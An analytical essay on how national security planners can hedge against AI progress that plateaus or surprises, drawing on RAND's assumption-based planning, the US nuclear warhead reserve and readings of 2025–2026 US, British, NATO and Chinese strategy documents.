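# How National Security Planning Hedges Against AI Progress That Stalls or Surprises

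## Why defense plans depend on forecasts, and what a hedge is

Defense planning means deciding now which weapons, units and skills a country will have ten, twenty or fifty years from now. Submarines and other major weapons take years to build, so planners commit money long before they know who the enemy will be or what that enemy will be able to build. Each commitment therefore relies on a forecast. Planners often leave that forecast implicit, and a method called assumption-based planning is designed to identify it. Since the early 2020s, it has become unusually hard to forecast what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, how soon, and who will have it.

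In the United States, defense planning is mainly the job of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Every four years it writes a national defense strategy, which names the main adversaries and the kinds of war to prepare for. Planners translate the strategy into force plans, which specify how many submarines and squadrons the military should have by a given date, and with what equipment. The Pentagon prices these plans each year in a rolling five-year budget, the Future Years Defense Program, and Congress approves the money, mostly one year at a time. A weapon or system with its own approved line in that budget is called a program of record. It has an office, a contractor and a place in next year's request, and it continues unless somebody stops it.

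The five-year plan due in early 2027 will run to 2032, a short horizon for defense planning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviews the costliest weapons every year, a portfolio of more than $2.4 trillion. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average time for a major program to deliver a capability had risen to over 12 years, so an average program that starts in 2027 will reach military units around 2039. The Pentagon also has a faster route, intended to take five years. But 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technologies, and so relied on a forecast that those technologies would be ready in time. GAO found programs leaving this route with nothing that units could use.

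Long service lives force planners to look much further ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Air Force decided after a 2014 study to replace its intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) with a new one, now called Sentinel, that would serve through 2075. The first capability should come in the early 2030s, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that the program would cost $141 billion. The decision came eight years before the release of ChatGPT and has to remain sound for half a century after it. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) names two more systems that should serve until late in this century: the F-35 fighter and the Columbia-class submarine, which will carry nuclear missiles. None of these systems would be useful in every future. For example, ICBMs are worth having only while nobody can shoot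 most of them down, and missile submarines only while nobody can find them.

### Two clocks

Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, argue that such long plans worked because two clocks were synchronized. One marks the pace at which a country develops its defenses, and the other marks the pace of science and technology, which determines what a potential enemy could build against them. While science moved at a familiar speed, a planner could extrapolate the state of sensors or missile defense some decades ahead and design for it. The researchers write that "AI will break that synchronization."

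Their evidence is three breakthroughs that an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have had to predict from the rate of progress at the time. In the standard competition for predicting protein shapes, accuracy on the most complex cases rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, it would have reached the level of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, in the 2070s. The weather model FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. Computing speed doubled about every 18 months in the 2010s, and at that rate the 15 to 16 doublings needed for such a gain would have taken until 2045. Researchers were finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year when an AI system proposed nearly 400,000, or about 160 years' worth.

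The paper also gives an economic reason to expect more of the same. If six mathematicians, at $20,000 a month each, produce one promising new idea a year for factoring large numbers, the problem on which much encryption rests, each idea costs roughly a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars, or about 30 cents each. An AI attempt could therefore be some three million times less likely to succeed than the human one and still be better value. This calculation somewhat overstates AI's advantage, since a thousand variations on one bad idea are not a thousand independent attempts. It also applies only where checking an answer is cheap. Generous and colleagues think codebreaking, designing shaped charges and identifying undersea vehicles all qualify.

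Planners have reason to be cautious about these examples. All three come from computation, in fields with plentiful data and a clear measure of success, and no laboratory had made most of the predicted compounds. When Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. A rival who discovers how to find submarines must still build the sensors and put them in the sea. The fielding lag, which is the time between an ability existing in a laboratory and military units being able to rely on it, slows attackers as well as defenders. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to setting a feast before a man whose "jaw is wired shut" when he spoke to Pruet and colleagues.

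The doubters also have some historical support. The present ICBM, the Minuteman III, entered service in 1970 with an intended life of 10 years, as GAO (2025) noted, and it is still on alert. The Air Force renewed its parts several times, but the larger reason it still matters is that defending against ICBMs stayed hard. Threats will probably outpace defense programs first in software and codebreaking, where an attacker needs no factory, and later in hardware that has to be manufactured. Even with hardware, the defender has little time to spare, because modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

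### Four ways to miss

Plans can be wrong about AI progress in two ways. A capability plateau is a period of years in which AI stops improving, or improves too slowly, in the abilities a plan depends on. A capability surprise is an AI ability that arrives sooner, is stronger, takes a different form or is held by a different country than the plan assumed. Whether progress counts as a plateau or a surprise depends on the plan. The same progress could be a plateau for an air force that has cut its pilots in favor of autonomous aircraft, and a surprise for one that has just ordered crewed fighters for the next forty years.

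A defense plan can fail by misjudging when AI will arrive. If AI arrives later than planned, a force may have given up old equipment or skills for a replacement that does not work yet. If it arrives earlier, as protein prediction did by half a century compared with the old trend, the force may be well prepared for the wrong contest.

It may also come on time, but to a rival. This miss is the hardest to foresee, because a country that found a decisive weakness in American forces would keep it secret. Generous and colleagues argue that the lack of public discoveries is therefore not reassuring, and that the American laboratories do not search on a large enough scale to know what others might find.

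The last miss is uneven progress, in which AI is strong in some abilities and weak in others. Pruet and colleagues observe that rapid advances have favored problems with a clear right answer, such as those in mathematics and science. Much of a commander's work has no such answer. A planner can overestimate AI by taking a mathematical proof as evidence that it can run a naval battle, or underestimate it by taking an arithmetic slip as evidence that it can't do anything. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, told them that decision-makers hear both "this will end the human race" and "this can't add 4 digit numbers". When progress is uneven, the same plan can face both a plateau and a surprise in one year.

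### The warheads in storage

Planners who accept that their forecasts may be wrong can prepare for that with hedges and options, which differ from forecasts and bets. A forecast is a statement about what will happen, with a probability attached if the forecaster is careful. A bet is a commitment that succeeds only if the forecast comes true. Sentinel, for example, is a bet that ICBMs will still be able to get through defenses in 2075. A hedge is a step that planners pay for now to limit the loss if their main forecast proves wrong. An option is a smaller payment that lets them choose later whether to take a bigger step. Options often serve as hedges, but planners still have to build the protection once they learn that the forecast was wrong.

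The clearest formal hedge in American defense is a stock of stored nuclear warheads. In 1994 the United States was cutting its deployed weapons on the forecast that Russia would keep reforming. In that year's Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon kept the forecast but prepared for it to be wrong. "We want to hedge against a reversal of reform in Russia," Defense Secretary William Perry told reporters (Federation of American Scientists, 1994). The review never produced a final report, so its reasoning has to come from speeches and later documents. The fullest is *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (Bodman and Gates, 2008), by George W. Bush's secretaries of energy and defense. It calls the policy "lead and hedge," which means leading in reductions but keeping the removed warheads, along with enough missiles and bombers to carry them.

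The reserve covers two main failures, one technical and one political. If every warhead of one type turns out to have a fault, the military can deploy another type instead. If a rival turns hostile, the military can add warheads to missiles that have room for them, such as the Minuteman III, which carries one and could carry three. *Cuts to the Hedge* (MacDonald, 2016) describes a 2013 government report which concluded that a reserve large enough for the technical failure would also be large enough for the political one. Planning for one failure at a time requires fewer warheads, but leaves too few if both happen together.

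The National Academy of Sciences' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) put the hedge stock at up to 5,000 stored strategic warheads, alongside 3,500 deployed under the START II treaty. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, estimate that about 1,930 warheads are in reserve and 1,770 are deployed, so the reserve has shrunk but is still larger than the deployed force.

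The cost of the reserve is harder to say, because the same laboratories, plants and guards look after both groups. The NNSA, the agency that builds and maintains the warheads, asked for $27.4 billion for weapons work in fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Budget Office projected $946 billion for all US nuclear forces from 2025 to 2034, Defense Daily reported. The reserve accounts for a modest part of these sums. For scale, MacDonald puts the cost of extending the life of the W76, the most common warhead, at about $4 billion.

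During the Cold War, warheads had design lives of 10 to 15 years, and the US production complex regularly replaced them with new designs. Between 1989 and 1993, the United States closed the plant that made plutonium cores, stopped developing and producing warheads, and suspended nuclear testing. Bodman and Gates trace the reserve of finished warheads directly to the loss of these capabilities. They wanted to revive the industry and store fewer weapons, which would replace a hedge with something closer to an option, the ability to build warheads if needed.

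Boyd (2014), in *Hedging Nuclear Deterrence*, doubted that the option could be used in time. Officials aimed to design and produce a new warhead in three to four years, but Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union went from a pact to total war in under two. Stored warheads also take time to ready, and the official handbook that Boyd cites allows 6 to 24 months for the more readily available part of the reserve and 24 to 60 months for the rest. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, argues instead that the United States and Russia could field hundreds more weapons within weeks. The disagreement matters because a hedge can't limit losses from a crisis that unfolds before the hedge is ready.

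Some critics would drop much of this hedge. MacDonald considers both failures extremely unlikely and points out that Britain and France keep no reserve against technical faults. Hedging against bad relations also made relations a little worse. A stock of warheads that can go back on missiles looks to the other side like preparation for a breakout, and Russian critics of START II gave that as a major reason to oppose ratifying it. Planners who hedge against a rival's AI face the same problem whenever the rival can see what they are buying.

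Still, the reserve is a useful standard for judging other hedges. The government named the failures it feared, set aside a countable stock against them, and said how long the stock would take to ready. An outsider like Boyd could check those times against history.

### Planning for the wrong speed

If AI progress is simplified to either fast or slow, a forecast can be wrong in two ways, and each leads to a different kind of loss. The Army's augmented-reality headset for close combat is a fair parallel for a plan that expects fast progress and gets slow progress, although it was not mainly an AI program. GAO reported in June 2026 that three acquisition efforts over eight years had yet to deliver an operational capability. The Army lost money and time, and went without whatever it would otherwise have bought.

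Pruet and colleagues use the Columbia-class submarine to illustrate a plan that expects slow progress and gets fast progress. In their example, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century of progress at the old rate and reached the point planners expected around 2130, about fifty years after the submarines are due to retire. The last of the twelve boats would not yet have made its first deployment. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and Pruet also co-wrote the Los Alamos paper, so the two sources are not independent. Faster science would also help the submarine's designers, and seawater may limit sensing in ways that no research can overcome. But if the submarines became detectable, the United States would lose the part of its nuclear force whose deterrent value depends on staying hidden, and money could not quickly replace it.

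Analysts use "regret" to mean how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have. In the table, regret is low on the diagonal, where the plan matches the outcome.

| | AI progress turns out fast | AI progress turns out slow |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan for fast AI** | Forces are ready to use the new abilities and to face them. | Years of spending yield equipment that units cannot use, as with the Army's headset. |
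| **Plan for slow AI** | Better sensors expose Columbia-class submarines decades before their retirement. | Long-lived systems keep their value, as the Minuteman III did. |

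## Finding the AI forecast inside a strategy document

The officials who put warheads into storage in 1994 could name the forecast they were hedging, which was that Russia would keep reforming. Documents about military AI seldom state the forecast behind them. They list deadlines, purchase orders and new offices, and the reader has to infer what belief about AI would make these sensible. Analysts at RAND, a nonprofit research institution that works for the US military, developed a method for doing this around the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet threat that the Army had planned against for forty years was disappearing.

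*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method after four years of work, much of it on Army 21, an exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead at how the Army might have to change the way it fights. The Army had been projecting current trends into a most likely future. The RAND team objected that in unsettled times no single future is very likely, so a plan built for one can go badly wrong. They started from the plan instead, because planners can find out what it assumes even though they can't know what the world will be like in 30 years.

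### Working back from orders to beliefs

The first step is to list the plan's assumptions. Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organization's current operations or plans. They deliberately left truth out of the definition. They treat even a factual-sounding statement such as "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, because somebody estimated the number by indirect means. Some assumptions are explicit, including those that a superior has ordered planners to make. Others are implicit, because nobody noticed them or wanted to write them down. For example, the Army concept that RAND examined implicitly assumed that a separate Army would still exist in 15 years.

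To find a strategy's implicit forecasts, the planner looks for sentences about what the organization will do and asks what would have to be true for that to be the right choice. This works only if the organization had a plausible alternative. An army that plans to stress offensive operations could have stressed defense, so it must expect something about future battlefields to favor attack. A plan to produce the highest quality soldiers doesn't reveal a forecast, because no army would plan the opposite. AI strategies contain many sentences of this second kind, and a reader can skip them.

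Most assumptions can also be set aside, because the plan would survive if they proved false. The RAND team kept an assumption only if its failure would force significant changes. *Assumption-based planning*, a later book on the method, calls such assumptions "load-bearing" (Dewar, 2002). The Army had spent a great deal preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would stay much the same if it had to fight alone. If its long-range weapons stopped working, the whole concept would be in trouble. The team and the officers who had drafted the concept agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. The team printed nine of them as examples and judged that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably load-bearing. This is a single case, and the team did the sorting themselves, but it is a good reason to look for the assumptions a strategy leaves unstated.

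The second step is to ask which of these assumptions could fail during the plan's life. Any of them could fail eventually, so the planner needs an end date. People asked about the future tend to give their best guess. RAND wanted the full range of what could happen, so it told 16 experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to work out what the Army now did. Before answering, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. An expert who asked whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield was conceding that they might not. The team thought outsiders could be better than insiders at this step, although the first step needs people who know the organization well. For an AI plan, that suggests having staff officers find the assumptions and AI researchers look for ways they could fail.

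The last three steps identify signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for each vulnerable assumption. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that the assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail. In Dewar's example of a dinner planned for outdoors, the signpost is a morning forecast of evening rain. A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails. A hedging action prepares for its failure, such as clearing a space indoors for the dinner.

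Royal Dutch/Shell provides the best example in the 1993 report. The company was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field, which would pay only if gas prices stayed high. An informal European agreement to buy no more than 35% of gas from the Soviet Union helped keep them high. Shell's planners imagined Soviet reforms that would end the limit, and watched for people who might lead those reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev. As hedges, the company cut the platform's cost and declined to buy oil companies at the high prices its rivals were paying. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves for half their price six months earlier. It had also begun a shaping action, research on a cleaner gasoline that it could sell for more. The story comes from Peter Schwartz, a former Shell planner, and nobody has counted the Shell scenarios that never proved useful. Dewar and colleagues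 concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works.

They also give a rule for deciding which actions to pay for now. Suppose a signpost would appear W months before the assumption fails, and the hedge takes H months to work. The planner can wait for the signpost if W is at least H. If there would be no warning, the planner can wait only if the hedge would work quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise the organization should consider starting at once. Boyd was in effect objecting that H was larger than W for stored warheads, since a crisis could develop faster than technicians could ready them.

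### The Pentagon's memo of January 9, 2026

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, a six-page memo in which Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department's senior leaders to make the military an "AI-first" force. He set up seven leading projects, including drone swarms, battle-planning agents and a website that gives three million military and civilian staff access to AI models. He wanted a first demonstration of each within six months. The RAND method works best on mature plans with tight budgets, where trade-offs expose what the planners believe. This memo contains almost no prices, so the planners' beliefs show mainly in its deadlines and in the risks that Hegseth told people to accept.

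Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be in use "within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for choosing models. This makes sense only if each new model is enough better than the last to justify replacing it across the whole department. Hegseth evidently thinks so, since he wrote that models were becoming "smarter and more robust every day". Two or three releases in a row that did no better on the department's own tasks would be evidence against his view. Companies' published scores would not be enough to test it, because a model can improve at mathematics without getting better at sorting intercepted messages.

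The clause also works only if the best models are public. A company might keep its strongest model for itself or offer it only to selected customers, and a rival government might have one it never announces. Either way, the Pentagon could meet its target every time and still be behind the best models.

If AI stalled, the clause would do little harm, because Hegseth tied it to model releases rather than fixed dates, and there would be no new models to install. The purchasing criterion would become a nuisance, since it would still favor vendors who update quickly over those whose products are cheaper or more reliable.

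Program managers who buy AI must insist on modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to replace a component without the main contractor's help. This requirement is based on a forecast that AI components will improve faster than the systems around them. The forecast is safe for most weapons, because major programs take an average of 12 years to deliver, according to GAO, which leaves time for many generations of software. It would fail if the best results came from systems whose model, sensors and hardware one company had designed together, so that replacing any part made the whole worse. The interface could also go out of date, since one designed for software that answers questions may not suit software that runs a machine for days.

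Hegseth justified this clause with "the AI arms race", but it would make sense without an arms race. If AI progress stalled, the department could still use the clause to drop a supplier that raised its prices, went bankrupt or turned out to have a security flaw. If AI improved unexpectedly fast, the department could install better components sooner. Modular design is an option, in the sense used for the nuclear reserve, and the closest thing to a two-sided hedge in the memo.

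A race "for the foreseeable future" has no end date, so no date can prove the phrase wrong. But it depends on the beliefs that a lead of some months will turn into a military advantage and that the advantage will last long enough to matter, and evidence could undermine either. If rivals could copy each American advance within weeks at a fraction of the cost, the leader would be paying for everybody's research. An agreement to limit some uses of AI would also change the contest. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published seven months after the memo, accepts that "cooperative mutual restraint" can serve American interests in some areas. Its examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space, not AI.

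A stall in AI progress would end the race to be first with a new model, since there would be less to gain from winning it, but it might intensify the race to put AI to military use. Rivals would gradually obtain models as good as America's, and the advantage would pass to whichever military had learned to use them best. Hegseth describes the American lead as a lead in "integrating this technology", so part of his argument would still hold.

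Hegseth wrote that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, but he did not define "alignment". AI researchers use the word for getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In a large bureaucracy it more often means agreement among offices, and since the sentence comes in a passage about adoption rates and cycle times, either reading is possible. He may have been making an ordinary complaint about slow coordination, or judging that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using AI that doesn't fully pursue its intended goals.

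The comparison can be written down. Let V be the military value of having a system one month sooner, and d the number of months that the department saves by skipping checks. Let p be the added probability of a serious failure, and L the loss if it happens. Skipping the checks is right when

d × V > p × L

Hegseth is in effect claiming that this holds across the department for as long as the race lasts. It probably holds for a tool that drafts routine letters, where L is tiny. For an agent that helps choose targets, V is larger, but L may be larger by much more. The same model may also serve thousands of units at once, so one flaw could cause many failures on the same day.

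Of the memo's main clauses, this is the one a stall would weaken most. Part of V comes from keeping up with rivals whose AI is improving, and a stall would shrink that part without changing p or L. Faster progress would not necessarily strengthen the clause, because more capable systems make speed more valuable but can also do more damage. A serious accident with a hastily fielded system would be evidence against the clause, as would signs that rivals had gained nothing in the months that checking would have taken. But Hegseth told his subordinates to accept the judgment, which leaves them little reason to look for such evidence.

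Near the end, Hegseth asks the department to imagine how it would have designed its procedures if "current AI technology" had existed at the time, and to redesign them accordingly. This instruction doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. It would still have made sense if AI had stopped improving the day he signed it, provided that the AI of January 2026 was useful. Trials in which the old procedures did as well as the new ones would count against it. The danger is that once the old procedures are gone, nobody will remember how to do the work without AI.

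Two smaller passages describe plans that would suffer if AI progress stalled. One of the seven projects, Open Arsenal, aims at "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". That is conceivable for software, but a physical weapon needs materials, a factory and safety checks however good the AI is. Hegseth also counts on the "hundreds of billions" that private companies are investing in AI, which the department intends to draw on for computing power. If AI stalled, investors would probably cut that spending, and the department would lose some of that computing power as well as the better models it expected.

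The memo does include one way to notice if AI falls short of expectations. Hegseth wants AI projects to get more money or end based mostly on measures of their usage and mission impact. Mission impact is a reasonable signpost, but usage is a poor one because he has just ordered everyone to use AI, so usage can be high even if the tools don't help.

The remaining steps can be applied to the belief that new models will keep getting better at military work. A good signpost would be the scores of successive models on a fixed set of the department's own tasks, kept secret so that vendors could not train for them. To shape the outcome, the department could give vendors realistic military problems to work on. As a hedge, it could keep written procedures and enough people who can do each critical job without AI. One disappointing release is weak evidence of a plateau, so recognizing one might take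 a year or more, and the experienced people may have left by then. The department has to start hedging now because rebuilding their skills could take longer than the warning allows.

The timing rule leads to the same conclusion for some surprises. If a rival's AI learned to break American codes, the rival would keep it secret. The United States would have no warning, and replacing encryption across a government is slow. The White House strategy does include modernizing cryptography.

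The six pages support only limited conclusions, because Hegseth also refers to special initiatives in classified annexes, including one that accompanied the memo under separate cover. That annex may contain hedges, or forecasts quite different from the public ones. But most program managers will work from the public text, so hedges they haven't heard of can't change what they buy.

### Dates, tempos, budgets, definitions and silences

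The January memo gives most of its forecast in terms of pace. Other documents express theirs through dates, budget lines or definitions, and sometimes by leaving a subject out.

Dates are the easiest sign of a forecast to find, though a date may not be a prediction about AI. In its *Final Report* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, urged the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This mostly meant having the data, computing power and trained staff to use AI widely. The date was more a target for the government than a forecast about the technology, and much of the preparation would have stayed useful if AI progress had stalled. An agency with its data in order would also have been better placed to use ChatGPT, which appeared 20 months after the report.

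Britain's *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) depends more directly on what AI can do. It promises a "digital targeting web" in 2027, a network through which sensors, commanders and weapons can pass targets to one another. This requires AI that can sort sensor data reliably enough by then. But much of the work is on networks and data standards, which could delay the project even if AI progresses on schedule.

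A date in a strategy document can also be someone's goal. The US intelligence agencies' *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 judges that China aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. China could miss that goal, or reach it even if AI had stopped improving, so a planner still needs a separate estimate of what AI will be able to do in 2030.

Tempo also appears in the presidential memorandum that governs AI across the national security system. President Biden issued a version in October 2024, which President Trump replaced with NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), NSPM-11 requires agencies to review key guidance every year, which implies that AI is expected to change enough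 in a year to make the rules out of date. With the 30-day clause, a model could be in use within a month of its release, under rules last reviewed eleven months earlier.

NATO's *Science & Technology Trends 2025–2045* covers 20 years and identifies a race for superiority in AI and quantum technology as one of six large trends. The previous edition covered 2023 to 2043, so a planner who has to act on one edition can expect a correction soon. This reduces the risk of relying on a 20-year forecast.

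Budget lines show how strongly planners believe a forecast. The 2021 commission wanted federal funding for non-defense AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That schedule assumes that researchers can absorb the money and that returns will not fall much as funding grows. Britain's review reserves at least 10% of the defense equipment budget for novel technologies, so the government could spend the money on other new technologies if AI disappointed. Hegseth's memo mentions a "Joint Acceleration Reserve", money that he can withhold from other uses and assign later. He can choose which AI projects to fund, but he is committed to accelerating some of them.

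Forecasts are harder to notice in definitions. The October 2024 memorandum defined a frontier AI model roughly as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition would still cover the best models in a stall, and it would cover new ones after a breakthrough without an amendment. The same memorandum directed a government institute to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before their release. That directive was based on the assumptions that the models might become dangerous and that the companies would cooperate.

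The terms Chinese military strategists use imply a forecast about AI. They describe war as passing from a mechanized stage to an "informatized" one, built on networks and data, and then to an "intelligentized" one, in which AI plays a central part. *China's National Defense in the New Era*, a 2019 government white paper, described intelligent warfare as on the horizon. This theory assumes that the next stage will come and leaves only the timing uncertain. If AI stalled, planners who assume this might treat the stall as a delay and keep spending. However, Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles and found defense experts worried about technological obstacles that could keep their military from benefiting from AI.

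Omissions need the most careful reading, because what one document leaves out is weak evidence of what the government believes. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that the August strategy names 15 critical technology areas and divides AI into 12 subfields without mentioning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A reader might infer that the government expects the AI that matters to stay in the hands of companies Washington can buy from and regulate. Planning around that forecast would be dangerous if a rival or a terrorist group could download a model nearly as good. But the strategy describes its lists as incomplete, and the White House fact sheet on NSPM-11, from two months earlier, directs agencies to adapt the best "commercial and open-source technologies".

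### The strategy that mentions hedging

The August strategy is the most explicit of these documents about uncertainty. According to Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, it is the first White House document with that title since 1995. The White House acknowledges "significant uncertainty" about how and when some technologies will affect national security. It says artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, could bring fundamentally new opportunities and threats. It calls technological resilience "a form of hedging" against developments that might upset the strategic balance.

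The strategy's main approach to uncertain technologies is to lead in them, which would reduce the risk that a breakthrough surprises the United States. This is a sensible hedge against a rival's success, but it offers little protection against a plateau because the money goes into the technology that has stalled.

The strategy's case for redundancy is more useful. The White House proposes to duplicate important functions across systems that do not share the same weaknesses, with the nuclear force as its model. An enemy would have to find submarines, destroy dispersed missiles and stop bombers, and "No single breakthrough defeats all three." For AI, this could mean keeping a second way to do a job without AI, which would help if AI stalled, failed or came under attack.

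In the nuclear example, the three kinds of weapon protect each other only if breakthroughs against them are unlikely to arrive together, and AI may weaken that assumption. Generous and colleagues argued that AI could speed up many sciences at once. If they are right, the same acceleration could produce better submarine detection and better missile defense within a few years of each other. The time needed to field them would slow an enemy, but planners who treat the risks to each kind of weapon as independent would underestimate the chance of losing two.

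### From "artificial" to "super"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley (2026), explains that agencies must now write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in new reports, websites, policy papers and other documents that are not laws. For now, the new term means the same thing as the old one does in federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives set by people, including software that recommends films.

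Legally, the order contains no forecast, but the word "superintelligence" implies one in ordinary use, where it typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump called it "a much more accurate term" in early December, but some experts find it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

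The change in terminology mostly confuses planners. A contingency plan that begins "when super intelligence arrives" used to refer to a future event, but an official could now argue that September's executive order met that condition. Anyone comparing plans over time also has to search for both terms, because existing laws, contracts and regulations keep the old wording, the January memo still refers to AI, and Giella found that some agencies had not switched by December.

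Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. That definition may contain a real forecast. If it names abilities, such as outperforming experts across most fields, instead of relabeling the existing definition, it would commit the government to a view of where AI stands or is going. Until Congress acts, the safest practice is to ignore the label and write down the ability that a plan needs, such as identifying a vehicle correctly in 99 of 100 images.

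### Comparing the documents

The table covers only what the public texts contain. Its last column lists protections against rivals, suppliers and dangerous models more often than protections against AI that falls short of expectations.

| Document | Where the forecast lies | Belief it needs | Hedge in the public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI commission, 2021 | Date and budget | AI will soon matter enough to justify reorganizing and rapid growth in research | Data and training that keep their value in a stall |
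| US memorandum, October 2024 | Definition that moves with the frontier | Models will keep improving and may become dangerous | Voluntary testing before release |
| US threat assessment, 2025 | Date | China will pursue AI leadership by 2030 | None, since it describes threats and leaves the response to others |
| Britain's defense review, 2025 | Date and budget share | AI can help link sensors to weapons by 2027 | Innovation money that can move to other technologies |
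| NATO's outlook, 2025 | 20-year horizon | AI will be central to military competition for decades | Frequent new editions |
| China's white paper, 2019 | Theory of stages | War will become "intelligentized" | None in the theory, though experts discuss obstacles in journals |
| Department of War memo, January 2026 | Tempo | New models will keep repaying fast adoption | Modular design |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 (White House fact sheet) | Tempo | Guidance goes out of date within a year | Several vendors and a reserve of outside experts |
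| White House technology strategy, August 2026 | Stated uncertainty and silence | American leadership will reduce surprise | Redundancy across different technologies |
| "Super intelligence" order, September 2026 | Definition | None so far | None |

NSPM-11 requires the use of several vendors, which protects the military if one company fails, raises its prices or withdraws its product. This gives less protection against a plateau in AI progress, because the leading companies use similar methods and could all stall together. The reserve of outside experts is more flexible, since the same people can explain either a breakthrough or a disappointment.

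### Strategies as speeches

Many people who write strategies would find this way of reading them naive. A secretary who wants three million people to change how they work can't fill the order with reasons why the change might fail. Hegseth writes as if giving a speech, asking for a "Warrior Ethos" and a "Wartime" approach to obstacles. Companies and rivals also read these documents, and a caveat might discourage companies from building for the military and encourage rivals to compete. Other documents, including the August strategy, exist partly because Congress requires them. On this view, the hedges are in budgets, contracts and classified plans rather than in strategies.

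A hedge can exist without being written into a strategy document. The 1994 nuclear review never produced a final report, but the hedge was real because the warheads were in storage. The largest American hedge against an AI plateau may be the rest of the defense budget. The major weapons that GAO reviews are largely ships, aircraft and missiles that the Pentagon would still have if AI stopped improving. No AI strategy needs to mention them. A later document can also correct an earlier one. Nearly five months after Hegseth told the department to accept imperfect alignment, Trump directed agencies to assure that the AI systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", according to the White House fact sheet.

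The defense is weaker for a document that gives orders. Hegseth's memo assigns tasks with deadlines of 30, 60, 90 and 180 days, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. People will carry out those instructions whether or not he meant the surrounding language literally. Some of the orders could also remove the hedge that the older force provides, because he wants AI to transform "every aspect of the Department". Leaders can also come to believe their own speeches. RAND's summary of Dewar's book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

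A missing caveat is a reason to ask whether the department has a hedge as specific as the nuclear reserve. If an official can answer with a named failure, a budget line and a number of months, omitting the caveat from the strategy did no harm. A leader who thinks that expressing doubt publicly would slow the department can ask privately. Dewar and colleagues took no position on whether organizations should publish their most awkward assumptions, but they wanted somebody to review them, in private if necessary.

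## Setting the range of AI progress to plan against

The main assumption in Hegseth's memo is that each new AI model will be better at military work than the last. A planner then has to decide how far off that assumption could be by 2032, when the five-year plan now in preparation ends. A range is more useful than a single best guess because it shows how wrong the guess might be. At the low end, AI may be too weak for the jobs the plan gives it, and at the high end, a rival's AI may be too strong for the plan's defenses.

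### Dates that keep moving

In April 2026, RAND reviewed published forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compared several forecasting methods and found that their estimates of when AGI will arrive had moved earlier.

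| Method | Slower or older estimate | Faster or newer estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys of AI researchers | 2060, asked in 2022 | 2047, asked in 2023 | Answers change with the wording |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | About 2070, in 2020 | About 2033, in early 2026 | Its test for AGI is easier than most |
| Models of computing power | About 2050, in 2020 | About 2030, with newer data | Nobody knows how much computing human-level AI needs |
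| Trends in task length | Week-long tasks in the late 2020s, on the 2019–2025 trend | Late 2026 or early 2027, on the latest trend | A trend line can't predict a break |

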